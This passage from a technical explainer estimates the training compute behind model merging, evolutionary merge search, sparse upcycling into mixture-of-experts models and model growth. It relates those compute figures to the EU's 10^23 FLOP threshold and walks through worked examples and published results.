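That is 0.008% of the 8.4e22 FLOP spent on pre-training B, the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples. It is also more than 100,000 times the compute needed to build the candidates, since 1,000 merges of three parents take 4.2e13 FLOP. At 500 tokens per item and 10 billion parameters, the path search would take 2.6e19 FLOP.

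*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring the candidates in Sakana's 1,000-candidate search took about 4e18 FLOP. The formula gives the same figure if each item takes about 270 tokens. The paper also estimates that the whole search would take over a month on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. An A100 at peak speed would perform 4e18 operations in three and a half hours. The 4090 is slower, but most of the gap probably comes from generating text one token at a time, which leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle while it fetches weights from memory. A developer who estimated the FLOP from chip-hours, assuming the utilisation typical of training, would get a figure many times too high.

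Training the parents took far more compute than the search. Shisa Gamma descends from a version of Mistral-7B trained on another 100 billion tokens of Japanese text. This additional training took 4.2e21 FLOP by the 6ND formula, about 600 times as much as the example search.

### Cheaper scores and movable boundaries

MERGE³ saves compute by scoring each candidate on a small random sample of the problems and estimating the rest. The estimate uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The probability that model m answers item i correctly is

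P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_i · γ_m + β_i)),

where γ_m describes the model's abilities, α_i the abilities that the item calls for and β_i its difficulty. The parents answer the full set once, which fixes their abilities. Mencattini and colleagues then assume that a merged model's abilities are a weighted sum of its parents', so a few answers are enough to estimate the weights and predict the remaining answers.

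With 2% of the data, scoring took 7.7e16 FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the compute used by the full search. The resulting model was less accurate on the Japanese mathematics test than the one from the full search, although the paper's abstract describes the method as "preserving performance". The results in other languages are stronger. A merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models beat each of them in its own language on a science test, by 4 to 19 points. To check whether the search was merely fitting its small sample, the team also merged an Italian model with itself. Accuracy did not improve, so the gains in the real merges probably came from the other parents.

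Sakana's later method, M2N2, still scores candidates in full, but it lets the search vary which weights share a coefficient. Earlier searches fixed this in advance, with one coefficient per layer or per model. M2N2, introduced in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025), keeps an archive of models and repeatedly merges two of them around a random split point. If the mixing ratio is 0.8, the weights before the split are mixed 80 to 20 and those after it 20 to 80. The merged model enters the archive if it beats the worst model there. It can then be merged again, so the splits accumulate and divide the network more finely.

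Two other rules keep the archive varied. Models that solve the same problem share the reward for it, so a model gains most from problems that few others solve. The search also selects a second parent that does well on problems where the first does badly.

In one experiment, the team merged WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained for tasks such as online shopping. Each method got 1,000 evaluations, which took about 24 hours on four H100 chips. M2N2 averaged 63.5 on the mathematics and shopping tests, and CMA-ES with one coefficient per layer averaged 49.1. Abrantes and colleagues suspect that the fixed layer boundaries limited CMA-ES. That can explain only part of the gap, because M2N2 without split points still averaged 61.2. The M2N2 merge was also much worse at mathematics than WizardMath alone, scoring 40.2 compared with 74.2.

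### Search compared with gradient descent

A developer who has test problems with known answers could also train on them. *A Broader Look at Model Merging* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares searching for a merging coefficient with training on the same data. The search tries 10 or 11 values of a single coefficient shared by all the parents, so it is much smaller than an evolutionary search. The training starts from a merged model and adjusts its weights by gradient descent. A third method uses gradient descent to adjust only the coefficients.

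Gradient descent on the weights needed slightly more memory than coefficient search. For image models, it also took more time and FLOP, and gradient descent on the coefficients took the most. For language models, gradient descent was faster than coefficient search, because the search has to generate each candidate's answers token by token.

The ranking by FLOP follows from the settings for the image models. Eleven forward passes over the data take 22N FLOP per token. Training the weights for up to 10 rounds takes up to 60N, and the 20 rounds allowed for the coefficients take roughly 120N. Ten rounds of training the weights therefore take as much compute as scoring 30 candidates. An evolutionary search with 1,000 candidates takes 2,000N, about 33 times as much as training the weights, which reverses the ranking.

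The extra compute for gradient descent raised accuracy. For a small image model merged by task arithmetic, coefficient search reached 62.4%, the best of several ways to tune the coefficients reached 65.1%, and gradient descent on the weights reached 80.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B, the corresponding scores were 80.0, 81.1 and 83.9. Gradient descent did worse when the team merged only two image tasks and had very few examples, because it overfitted them.

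Yang and colleagues also split the weight changes in the image model into two parts. The part that recombined the parents' task vectors added nothing to accuracy. The whole gain of about 18 points depended on the other part, which no choice of coefficients could have produced.

Akiba and colleagues had found the opposite. They fine-tuned each parent on the same 1,069 problems that guided their search, and the best result was 43.2%, compared with 52.0% from the weight search. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the starting points. Akiba and colleagues trained single parents, none of which was good at both Japanese and mathematics, while Yang and colleagues started from merged models. In the experiments with Qwen3-4B, gradient descent from the original pre-trained model reached only 70.1.

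### Are the scoring passes evaluation or training?

The fine-tuning in Sakana's comparison went through the problems three times. Full fine-tuning takes 6N per token, so three passes take 18N for each token of data, while the search took 2,000N. A count that includes only gradient training would therefore include the fine-tuning but omit the search, which used about 110 times as much compute on the same problems.

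The passes could be called evaluation because answering the questions doesn't change a candidate's weights. The whole weight search produces six numbers. The merged model's abilities come from its parents, and the inherited compute already includes their training. Developers also use test scores to choose between checkpoints, and few would call that training.

But the scores determine which weights the developer releases. If a candidate had answered differently, CMA-ES would have searched elsewhere and produced a different final model. This applies to rejected candidates too, since their scores steer the later batches. The final test, on 250 separate problems, did not affect the weights. Akiba and colleagues needed separate problems because a search, like training, can overfit the data it is scored on. They call the 1,069 search problems "training samples".

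Abrantes and colleagues also used M2N2 to evolve small networks that recognise handwritten digits, starting from random weights. This is a harder case because the networks have no trained parents and the method uses only random changes, merging and selection, without gradients. Everything the networks can do therefore comes from the scoring and selection, yet counting the scoring as evaluation would put their training compute at zero.

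Scoring passes are therefore more accurately counted as training when their results select the weights, and as evaluation when they only measure a finished model. The European Commission's exclusion of diagnostic evaluation fits the second case better than the first. The boundary is still blurred, because a developer who compares two checkpoints and releases the better one is also selecting weights by score.

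Counting the search rarely changes a language model's total compute by much. A search that processes T tokens takes 2NT FLOP, and pre-training on D tokens takes 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters. If the merged model is the same size as its base, the search adds T/(3D) of the pre-training compute, whatever that size is. In the example, T is 500 million and D is 2 trillion, which gives the same 0.008% as before.

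Long reasoning increases the share because each answer uses more tokens. If 1,000 candidates each wrote 20,000-token answers to 3,000 problems, the search would process 60 billion tokens and use 1% as much compute as B's pre-training. The merged model M from the first section, with 8.57e22 FLOP when each run counts once, is 1.4e22 FLOP short of the EU's 10^23 threshold. It would take about 2,000 searches of the size in the example to make up the difference.

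## Turning dense checkpoints into mixture-of-experts models

In sparse upcycling, a developer copies parts of a trained dense model several times to make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, then resumes pre-training. Merging and searching add little to the compute that a model inherits, but upcycling needs long further training, which can take about as much compute as the original training. The new model stores several times as many parameters as the dense model but can use about the same number for each token, or somewhat more.

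### From one dense model to eight experts

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token separately through a wide row of neurons, and it usually holds most of the parameters. Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, gave the basic recipe:

1. Copy the attention layers and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) without changes.
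2. Replace some or all of the feed-forward layers with groups of experts. Each expert starts as an exact copy of the layer it replaces.
3. Put a router in front of each group. The dense model has no such part, so the router's weights start out random.
4. Continue pre-training, so that the experts grow apart and the router learns which tokens to send where.

In the most common design, the router scores every expert for each token x and picks the k experts with the highest scores. It turns their scores into weights g that add up to 1. The output for k = 2 is

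y = g1 × E1(x) + g2 × E2(x),

where E1 and E2 are the two chosen experts.

Suppose a developer upcycles B, the 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and two thirds of its parameters are in feed-forward layers. That is 4.67 billion, which leaves 2.33 billion for everything else. With 8 experts, of which 2 are active, the new model has

2.33 + 8 × 4.67 = 39.7 billion parameters in total and
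2.33 + 2 × 4.67 = 11.7 billion active parameters.

Developers often label such a model "8×7B", but it has fewer than 56 billion parameters because its experts share one copy of the attention layers and embeddings. The router is a small matrix and hardly changes the totals.

Training takes 6 × 11.7e9 = 7.0e10 FLOP per token, so training on one trillion further tokens takes 7.0e22 FLOP. Pre-training B took 8.4e22 FLOP, which brings the cumulative compute to 1.54e23 FLOP, 55% of it inherited. The inherited compute counts only once, even though B's feed-forward weights went into eight experts, because copying them takes no arithmetic.

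This model passes the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold after about 230 billion further tokens if B's pre-training counts, and after 1.43 trillion if only new compute counts. With one active expert instead of two, each token would take the same compute as in B, and the trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Why the copies have to grow apart

If every expert is a copy of the old layer F and the router's mixing weights for the chosen experts add up to 1, the output is F(x) whichever experts the router picks. The upcycled model therefore behaves exactly like its parent before the first training step.

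A model with identical experts is no better than its parent, and at first the router gets no training signal. Shifting routing weight from expert E2 to expert E1 changes the output in proportion to E1(x) − E2(x), which is zero. The experts diverge only because the random router sends them different tokens, so they receive different updates. Two copies that always received the same tokens with the same routing weights would stay identical throughout training.

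The separation can be slow. In *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia upcycled a dense model of 2 billion parameters and measured the cosine similarity between each expert and the original layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction. When they kept the low learning rate from the end of pre-training, the similarity stayed close to 1 and the loss soon stopped improving. When they raised the learning rate to its earlier peak, the loss was worse at first but ended lower, and the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

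Some experts may also get no tokens. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) upcycled a 1.5-billion-parameter model by plain copying and found that the same two experts processed nearly all the tokens in every layer, while most of the others received few or none. Training included the usual penalty for uneven use, but applied it to the network as a whole. Applying it to each layer separately spread the tokens more evenly but did not improve the model's performance. The FLOP count is the same in both cases because each token passes through two experts, even if the other six learn nothing.

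### Noise, fresh neurons and finer experts

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to add random noise to each copy, the obvious way to separate them. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a little noise had almost no effect and a lot did harm. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) found no benefit either. Nakamura and colleagues did find a benefit when they added noise to half of the weights in each expert.

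Drop-Upcycling replaces whole neurons. A feed-forward neuron usually has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. For each expert, the developer picks a random half of the neurons and replaces all three sets with random values that have the same mean and spread as the old ones. The other half keep their trained weights. Any two experts therefore share about a quarter of the original neurons.

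The model as a whole loses little of the parent, because with eight experts the chance that all of them discard a given neuron is 0.5^8, or 0.4%.

Nakamura and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter parent on 1 trillion tokens and each mixture of experts on another 500 billion. The table gives average scores on 12 tests in Japanese and English. "New compute" excludes the 1.18e22 FLOP used to train the parent.

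| How the mixture of experts started | New compute (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense parent, for comparison | none | 32.5 |
| All weights random | 9.05e21 | 34.5 |
| Plain copies | 9.05e21 | 37.4 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 1.26e22 | 38.6 |
| Random experts, everything else inherited | 9.05e21 | 38.9 |
| Copies with noise | 9.05e21 | 39.1 |
| Drop-Upcycling, half the neurons new | 9.05e21 | 40.3 |

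The model with entirely random experts did better than the one with plain copies. It inherited only the attention layers, the embeddings and other small parts, yet it scored 4.4 points higher than the model trained from scratch. Drop-Upcycling scored 5.8 points higher than the model trained from scratch, so about three quarters of the benefit was available without any of the parent's feed-forward weights. The proportion was almost the same in the team's smaller models, which started from a parent with 152 million parameters.

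The best share of neurons to replace depends on how long training lasts. In runs of up to 150 billion tokens, replacing 10% or 25% looked promising early, but replacing 50% later overtook both. Replacing 75% or 100% kept too little of the parent model's knowledge.

He and colleagues tried a similar technique from Alibaba's Qwen2 models, which shuffles the neurons before copying and gives half of the expert weights new random values. It did not improve their 2-billion-parameter model. The runs covered only about 110 billion tokens, and the raised learning rate was already making the experts diverge, so re-initialization may have had less to add. The technique may also differ from Drop-Upcycling, since Nakamura and colleagues could not tell from the Qwen2 report's brief description whether the two methods are the same.

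Another way to get more varied experts is to make them smaller. A router that picks 1 of 8 full-size experts has 8 choices for each token, while one that picks 8 of 64 experts, each one-eighth the size, has 4.4 billion possible combinations with the same FLOP. The developer makes the small experts by slicing the feed-forward layer. This works because the layer's output is a sum over its neurons, so the outputs of eight slices add up to the output of the whole layer.

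The slices reproduce the old layer only if the router picks exactly one copy of each. Suppose a developer cuts the layer into slices A and B and makes two copies of each, for four experts with two active. A random router might pick both copies of A and leave out B. He et al. prevent this with virtual group initialization, which gives the first copies of A and B the same router weights and the second copies another shared set. The two highest scores then always belong to one copy of A and one copy of B.

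The router can also make the layer's output too small. Many routers calculate their weights over all the experts before choosing the top few, so the chosen weights add up to less than 1. With 64 experts, each weight starts near 1/64. The eight slices together give the old layer's output, but the router scales it to about 1/64 of its size, so the later layers receive a far weaker signal than they were trained on.

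The remedy is to multiply the expert weights by a constant, c. In Nvidia's 15-billion-parameter model, the signal passes through one weight matrix, a squaring step and a second matrix, so scaling both matrices by c multiplies the output by c² × c = c³. Restoring a factor of 64 therefore requires c = 4. He et al. tried 2, 2.5 and 4 and got the best results with 4. Scaling the weights also improved the 15-billion-parameter model's training loss by 1.5% when the experts were full-size.

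Finer experts helped only up to a point. On both of Nvidia's models, 64 experts beat 8, but increasing the number to 128 or 256 added little, and 256 did slightly worse on the larger model. In runs of a trillion tokens or more, fine and coarse experts reached similar losses. Nvidia has since built virtual groups and weight scaling into its training software, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026).

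Researchers are still proposing new ways to initialize the experts. *SPRI* (2026) is meant for developers who cannot afford a long second training run. It argues that plain copies are too alike, and that random changes damage knowledge the model has no time to relearn. It instead decomposes the parent's weight matrices and gives the experts different components, so that the variety comes from the trained weights.

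*MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) freezes the feed-forward layer and, instead of copying it, defines each expert by a mask that switches off some of its weights. In the main version, each of four experts keeps two of every four weights, and two experts are active. Since each expert uses half the weights, running two takes about as much arithmetic as running the original layer. Every feed-forward weight is inherited, and the new training only selects which of them to use.

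### How long the head start lasts

Komatsuzaki and colleagues compared upcycling with training the dense parent for longer and with training the same mixture of experts from scratch. They used Google's T5 language models and a family of image models. Upcycling turned half of the feed-forward layers into groups of 32 experts, which increased the smallest T5 model from 248 million to 2 billion parameters.

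Upcycling beat further dense training. The upcycled language models scored 1.5 to 2 points more than their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after extra training that used about half as much compute as the parent's training. One image model needed 58% more training to gain a percentage point on an image-recognition test if it stayed dense, and 13% more if it was upcycled.

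Upcycling's advantage over training from scratch was temporary. The from-scratch language model caught up when both models had received new training equal to about 120% of the parent's training compute. Komatsuzaki and colleagues therefore recommend upcycling when the new compute budget is smaller than the parent's, and training from scratch when it is much larger. At the crossing point, the upcycled model's cumulative compute is about 220% of the parent's and the from-scratch model's is about 120%, although the two perform equally well.

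Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the comparison at the Allen Institute for AI while designing OLMoE, an open mixture of experts. They upcycled OLMo-1B, a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens, into a model with 8 experts, 2 of them active. The model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled one after 500 billion tokens and began to pull ahead at about 600 billion. They put the catch-up point at 25% of the dense model's compute budget, compared with 120% in the earlier paper.

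The 120% is a ratio of chip time, while the 25% is a ratio of tokens (500 billion to 2 trillion). A model with two active experts uses more compute per token than its dense parent. If two thirds of OLMo-1B's parameters were in feed-forward layers, as in the example, the 25% would become about 42% when measured in FLOP. The two percentages would then differ by a factor of about three instead of about five.

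Muennighoff and colleagues also make the earlier result sound more favorable to upcycling than it was. In their illustration, a model trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion tokens matches an upcycled one with 400 billion tokens of new training. In the graph by Komatsuzaki and colleagues, the two models meet after equal amounts of new training. The OLMoE test also compares them at equal amounts, so the percentages do describe the same kind of crossing.

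Several differences between the experiments could explain the rest of the gap:

- **The parent's training.** OLMo-1B had seen far more text than a model of its size needs for efficient training. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that its weights had settled so firmly into a good dense solution that the experts had little room to explore. Long training also enlarges the denominator. The same 500 billion tokens would be 100% of the budget of a parent trained on 500 billion.
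- **The routing.** Komatsuzaki and colleagues mostly let each expert choose its tokens, which keeps all experts equally busy. In OLMoE, each token chooses its experts.
- **The architecture.** T5 has one network that reads the input and another that writes the output. OLMo, like most current language models, has a single network for both.
- **The learning rate.** Komatsuzaki and colleagues think that their from-scratch model improved faster partly because it trained at a higher rate. Nvidia's experiments show that the rate also matters a great deal for the upcycled model.

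Muennighoff and colleagues name the first three. They also say that upcycling forced them to keep some of OLMo-1B's settings, which made training unstable. That is a good reason to avoid upcycling, but it cannot explain the early crossing, because the from-scratch model in the test had the same settings. They planned to train OLMoE on 5 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as the dense checkpoint they would have upcycled, so they started from random weights.

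In a third study, by Nakamura and colleagues, the 1.5-billion-parameter parent was trained on 1 trillion tokens. After 500 billion more, the plain copies still led the from-scratch model by 37.4 to 34.5. The new compute was then 77% of the parent's, well past the point at which the from-scratch OLMoE model had caught up with the upcycled one. The from-scratch model was improving faster, so it might have caught up later. Drop-Upcycling improved about as fast as training from scratch and kept its lead to the end of every run. No single percentage fits all three studies, and in a later scaling law for upcycling, the benefit depends on how long the parent was trained.

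### Upcycling compared with more dense training

A developer who already has a strong dense model may care less about training from scratch than about how to use the next trillion tokens. Ethan He and colleagues studied this choice with Nemotron-4 15B, which Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens. That training took 7.2e23 FLOP by the 6ND formula. They trained three versions of the model on the same additional 1 trillion tokens and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects.

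The original model scored 59.3, and further dense training raised the score to 65.3. A version with 64 small experts, which used the same compute per token, reached 66.2. A version with 8 full-size experts, 2 of them active, used more compute and reached 67.6.

The paper mainly compares its best mixture-of-experts model, which scored 67.6, with the dense model after further training, which scored 65.3. The best model scored 8.3 points higher than the original, and 6.0 of those points came from training the dense model further on a different mix of data. Changing the architecture added 0.9 points at equal compute, and the remaining 1.4 came with a model that used more compute and also had larger experts. The advantage over dense training is clearer in the loss on held-out text, which was 4.1% lower at equal compute and 5.2% lower with the extra compute.

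Training the dense model on the additional trillion tokens took 9.0e22 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used to train its parent. That is small enough for upcycling to make sense under either of the crossing points above. The result is little evidence about whether upcycling makes sense for a developer who plans to use as much compute again as the parent's training did.

### What developers disclose

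Several well-known mixture-of-experts models began as dense checkpoints. Muennighoff and colleagues list Qwen2, MiniCPM and, reportedly, Mistral's Mixtral, and add that the developers of all three shared little about how they converted them. Any estimate of the compute Mixtral inherited has to assume that the report of its upcycling is correct.

Alibaba's Marco-MoE models, released in 2026, are much better documented. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (*Marco-MoE*, 2026) started from Qwen3-0.6B, a dense model with 0.6 billion parameters. To make Marco-Mini, the larger of their two models, they cut each feed-forward layer into four slices and used Drop-Upcycling to build 256 experts from the slices, with 8 active at a time. Marco-Mini has 17.3 billion parameters, of which 0.86 billion are active. They trained it on 5.1 trillion tokens in 29 languages.

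They report 1.56e23 FLOP of training compute for this model. The 6ND formula gives only 2.6e22 for the new training:

6 × 0.86e9 × 5.1e12 = 2.6e22.

The rest of the reported compute appears to come from training the parent, Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3 models were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens, which would have taken 1.30e23 FLOP for Qwen3-0.6B. Adding the upcycled model's own training brings the total to 1.56e23 FLOP. The same calculation comes within 1% of the reported compute for a version in 64 languages, which was trained slightly longer. The match is less close for the smaller Marco-Nano, at 1.48e23 FLOP calculated and 1.40e23 reported.

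If this reading is right, 83% of Marco-Mini's reported compute is inherited. Its new compute is about a quarter of the EU's 10^23 threshold and its cumulative compute is above it, so whether the model exceeds the threshold depends on which of the two is counted.

Jiang and colleagues compare Marco-Mini with Qwen3-4B, a dense model that took 8.64e23 FLOP to train. Marco-Mini averages 63.7 on the English tests and 50.9 on the multilingual ones, while Qwen3-4B averages 63.3 and 48.3. Marco-Mini therefore matches or beats the dense model on these tests with 5.5 times less compute, including the compute used to train the models it was built from. If only the new training were counted, the factor would be 33.

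It is less clear how much of this efficiency comes from upcycling. The team found that upcycling speeds up learning considerably compared with training from scratch, but that comparison covers only 100 billion tokens, and the final models trained on 5.1 trillion. In OLMoE's comparison, the from-scratch model caught up with the upcycled one after 500 billion tokens, or 25% of the number used to train the parent. The final models here trained on ten times as many tokens as that, but only 14% of their parent's 36 trillion. If the absolute number matters more than the share, a Marco-Mini trained from scratch might have done as well.

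Nakamura and colleagues report compute the other way. Their largest model has 18 billion parameters, 5.9 billion of them active, and comes from a 3.7-billion-parameter parent. It scored 44.4 on the 12 tests, about the same as a 13-billion-parameter dense model with 44.5. The abstract says that it needed about a quarter of the training FLOPs. The table shows what that covers:

| Model | Inherited (FLOP) | New (FLOP) | Cumulative (FLOP) | Average score |
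|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts from scratch | none | 1.98e22 | 1.98e22 | 40.1 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 2.70e22 | 1.98e22 | 4.68e22 | 44.4 |
| Dense, 3.7 billion, trained for longer | none | 5.58e22 | 5.58e22 | 41.1 |
| Dense, 13 billion | none | 7.43e22 | 7.43e22 | 44.5 |

When the parent's training compute is included, the upcycled model took 63% as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, instead of 27%. It still compares well with both dense models. The comparison with the from-scratch mixture of experts is harder to judge, because the upcycled model used 2.4 times as much cumulative compute. For someone who has neither model, a fair test would train the from-scratch version for another 2.70e22 FLOP, but the team did not run this test.

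Developers have also used upcycling outside language models. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) describes a multimodal model that starts from Wan2.2 5B, a dense video model. The parent's feed-forward layers have 14,336 neurons, and each of the 128 new experts has 1,024, too few to copy a whole layer. Each expert instead gets its own random sample of the parent's neurons. The chance that all 128 samples miss a given neuron is (13/14)^128, or about 1 in 13,000, so on average only about one neuron per layer appears in none of the experts.

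### Several dense parents

Upcycling can also combine the fine-tuned branches that merging methods average. The developer trains copies of one dense model on different subjects and keeps their feed-forward layers as separate experts. The combined model's training compute consists of the pre-training that all the branches share, the training of each branch, and any joint training after they are combined.

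The idea goes back to Branch-Train-Merge, which Li, Gururangan and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each branch starts from the same partly trained language model and then trains on one subject, without exchanging data or updates with the others. Different teams can therefore train the branches at different times and places. At the end, the developer either averages the weights into one model or runs several branches and combines their predictions, without any joint training. In the largest experiment, 64 branches with 22.4 billion parameters in total performed as well as a single model trained with 2.5 times as much compute.

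Branch-Train-MiX (Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) combines the branches into a mixture-of-experts model. The developer averages the branches' attention layers and embeddings, keeps each branch's feed-forward layers as experts, and adds a randomly initialized router. The developer then trains the combined model so that the router learns to choose between the experts and all the parts adjust to one another.

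Nakamura and colleagues tested this method on their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained three copies of the parent on 100 billion tokens each, one on Japanese, one on English and one on program code. These three and the original gave four sets of feed-forward layers, which they used twice each to fill eight experts. The mixture then trained on 500 billion tokens. Their figures separate as follows:

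- Shared: 1.18e22 FLOP for the parent's pre-training.
- Separate: 1.18e21 FLOP for each branch, or 3.5e21 for all three.
- Joint: 9.05e21 FLOP for the mixture of experts.

The cumulative compute is 2.43e22 FLOP if each run counts once. Adding the totals of the four dense models would count the shared pre-training four times and give 5.96e22 FLOP. Counting only the largest parent would leave out two of the branches and give 2.20e22 FLOP.

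Training the experts separately gave little lasting benefit. The mixture started ahead of the plain copies but improved at about the same pace, and it ended 1.2 points ahead after using 39% more new compute. Drop-Upcycling, which trains no separate branches, finished 1.7 points above the mixture. *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024) cites another study in which the lead of separately trained experts over plain copies shrank as training went on. Nakamura and colleagues offer a possible explanation from Mixtral's developers, that expertise in different subjects may not be the kind of variety that experts inside one model need.

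FlexOlmo, which Shi, Bhagia and colleagues presented in 2025, removes the joint training. They designed it for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation takes the same public model and adds a second expert to every layer. It freezes the public weights, including the public expert, and trains only the new expert and its part of the router. Because every new expert was trained alongside the same frozen weights, the experts can be combined in one model without further training.

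The largest FlexOlmo model has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active. It beat earlier merging methods by 10% on average over 31 tests, and outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts that had access to all the data and used the same training compute. Separate training did better here than in the work of Nakamura and colleagues, though the two teams used different models, data and tests.

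*Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes DUME, a method that also avoids joint training. DUME takes dense models that others have trained on separate subjects and averages all their weights outside the feed-forward layers. It calculates the router's weights directly by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large coefficients. Like RegMean, this requires some sample data and forward passes but no gradient descent. Training the router afterwards is optional, and in one setting it brought the combined model to 109.9% of the average performance of the separate dense models. All the dense models must have the same architecture.

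The table shows the four methods applied to B. Each method uses three branches trained on 100 billion tokens apiece, and Branch-Train-MiX adds 100 billion tokens of joint training with two active experts.

| Method | Shared (FLOP) | Each branch (FLOP) | Joint (FLOP) | Cumulative (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge | 8.4e22 | 4.2e21 | none | 9.66e22 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 8.4e22 | 4.2e21 | 7.0e21 | 1.04e23 |
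| FlexOlmo | 8.4e22 | 5.6e21 | none | 1.01e23 |
| DUME | 8.4e22 | 4.2e21 | forward passes only | about 9.7e22 |

A FlexOlmo branch takes more compute to train than the others, although most of its weights are frozen, because each token passes through both the public expert and the new one. Each of the 7 billion frozen parameters takes four operations per token and each of the 4.67 billion trainable ones takes six, for a total of 5.6e10 FLOP per token, compared with 4.2e10 for ordinary training of B.

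When organisations train experts separately, counting the combined model's compute requires them to share their figures. In this example, each organisation knows its own 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP and can look up the public model's total, but only someone who collects the figures from all three can see that the combined model exceeds 10^23 FLOP. Whoever combines the experts may have done almost no computation.

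The total can also go down. FlexOlmo lets users remove an expert if, for example, they have no licence for the data it was trained on. Removing one of the three new experts from the example model lowers its cumulative compute to 9.5e22 FLOP, back below the EU's threshold, without changing the remaining weights.

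## Starting a larger network from a smaller trained one

Model growth initializes a large network from the weights of a smaller trained one, so that the large network skips some of the early learning. The network can grow in width, with more neurons in each layer, or in depth, with more layers. Upcycling also enlarges a model, but it can leave the compute per token unchanged. Growth usually raises it, because every token passes through the added neurons or layers. Growth can still save training compute, because the small model uses less compute per token for its share of the training, and the large model may need fewer tokens afterwards.

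### Widening a layer

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens at Google showed in *Net2Net* (2015) how to widen a layer without changing what the network computes. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, h1 and h2, and the network's output is

y = 2 × h1 + 4 × h2.

To add a third unit, h3, the developer gives it the same incoming weights as h2. The two units then have the same value for every input. The developer also splits h2's outgoing weight of 4 equally between them:

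y = 2 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 2 × h3.

If an input gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 5, the old output is 6 + 20 = 26 and the new one is 6 + 10 + 10 = 26. In a real layer, the developer copies many randomly chosen units. If a unit ends up with c copies, including the original, each gets 1/c of the outgoing weight.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens tested this on Inception, an image-recognition network. They trained a narrow version, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million batches of images, while a randomly initialized one needed about 5 million to reach the same accuracy. This 40% saving doesn't account for training the narrow network.

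### Adding layers

A new layer has no effect on the output if it passes on exactly what it receives. Net2Net achieves this by setting the layer's weights to an identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method requires an activation function that gives the same result whether it is applied once or twice. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has this property, but the logistic sigmoid doesn't. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer adds its result to its input, so a new layer also passes on its input unchanged if its output weights are set to zero.

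Stacking repeats the trained layers, so a model with layers 1-2-3 becomes 1-2-3-1-2-3. The output changes because the signal now goes through each transformation twice.

*SOLAR 10.7B* (2023) describes a variant called depth up-scaling, used by the company Upstage. Upstage made two copies of a 32-layer model, removed the last 8 layers from one and the first 8 from the other, and joined the rest into a 48-layer model with 10.7 billion parameters. At the join, layer 24 feeds layer 9, which is a smaller jump than the one from layer 32 to layer 1 that joining the full copies would create. *XMainframe* (2024) uses the same method on DeepSeek-Coder 7B, removing 6 of the 30 layers from each copy to make a 48-layer model with 10.5 billion parameters. Models enlarged this way perform worse than the original models at first, but they recover quickly with further pre-training.

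Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared four ways to fill in the new weights in *Stacking Your Transformers*. They trained language models with 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, grew them to 1.1 billion parameters and trained them on another 97.5 billion tokens. The table gives the speed-up over training from scratch, counting the small model's compute.

| New weights | Growth in depth | Growth in width |
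|---|---|---|
| Copies of trained weights | +49.1% | −0.7% |
| Learned mapping from trained weights | +48.6% | −15.4% |
| Zeros | +46.6% | −17.9% |
| Random values | −25.7% | −13.8% |

Stacking performed far better than copying in width, even though only copying in width preserves the smaller network's function. Other teams have had more success with expanding width. *Scaling Smart* (2024) introduces HyperCloning, which expands a pre-trained model's layers while preserving its function, and reports that this method makes training the larger model 2 to 4 times faster.

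### Fixed and learned mappings

In *bert2BERT*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2021) adapted Net2Net to BERT, an early language model from Google. When they widened a 12-layer model from 54 million to 110 million parameters, the prediction loss rose from 1.67 to 1.70. When they instead copied the small matrices into the large ones and filled the remaining space with random values, the loss rose to 6.45.

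A second method fills part of each widened layer with weights from the next layer up, which intentionally changes the function the network computes. The model started with a higher loss than a function-preserving copy but learned faster. Training BERT-Base from scratch took 7.3e19 FLOP, compared with 5.1e19 when starting from function-preserving copies and 4.5e19 when starting from the next-layer mixture. Adding a first stage that trained only parts of the network at a time lowered the figure to 4.0e19, 45% less than training from scratch.

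The Linear Growth Operator, or LiGO, learns how to fill the large network. Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, write all the large model's weights as a linear function of the small model's:

θ_large = M × θ_small.

A full matrix M would be far too big to train, so they split it into a width part and a depth part and build each from small matrices. In the depth part, every new layer is a weighted mixture of the old ones:

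W_new,i = w_i1 × W_1 + w_i2 × W_2 + … + w_iL × W_L.

Stacking is the special case of LiGO in which one coefficient in each row is 1 and the others are 0. Net2Net's copying is a special case of LiGO's width part. LiGO trains the coefficients for 100 steps, uses them to build the large model, and then trains that model as usual.

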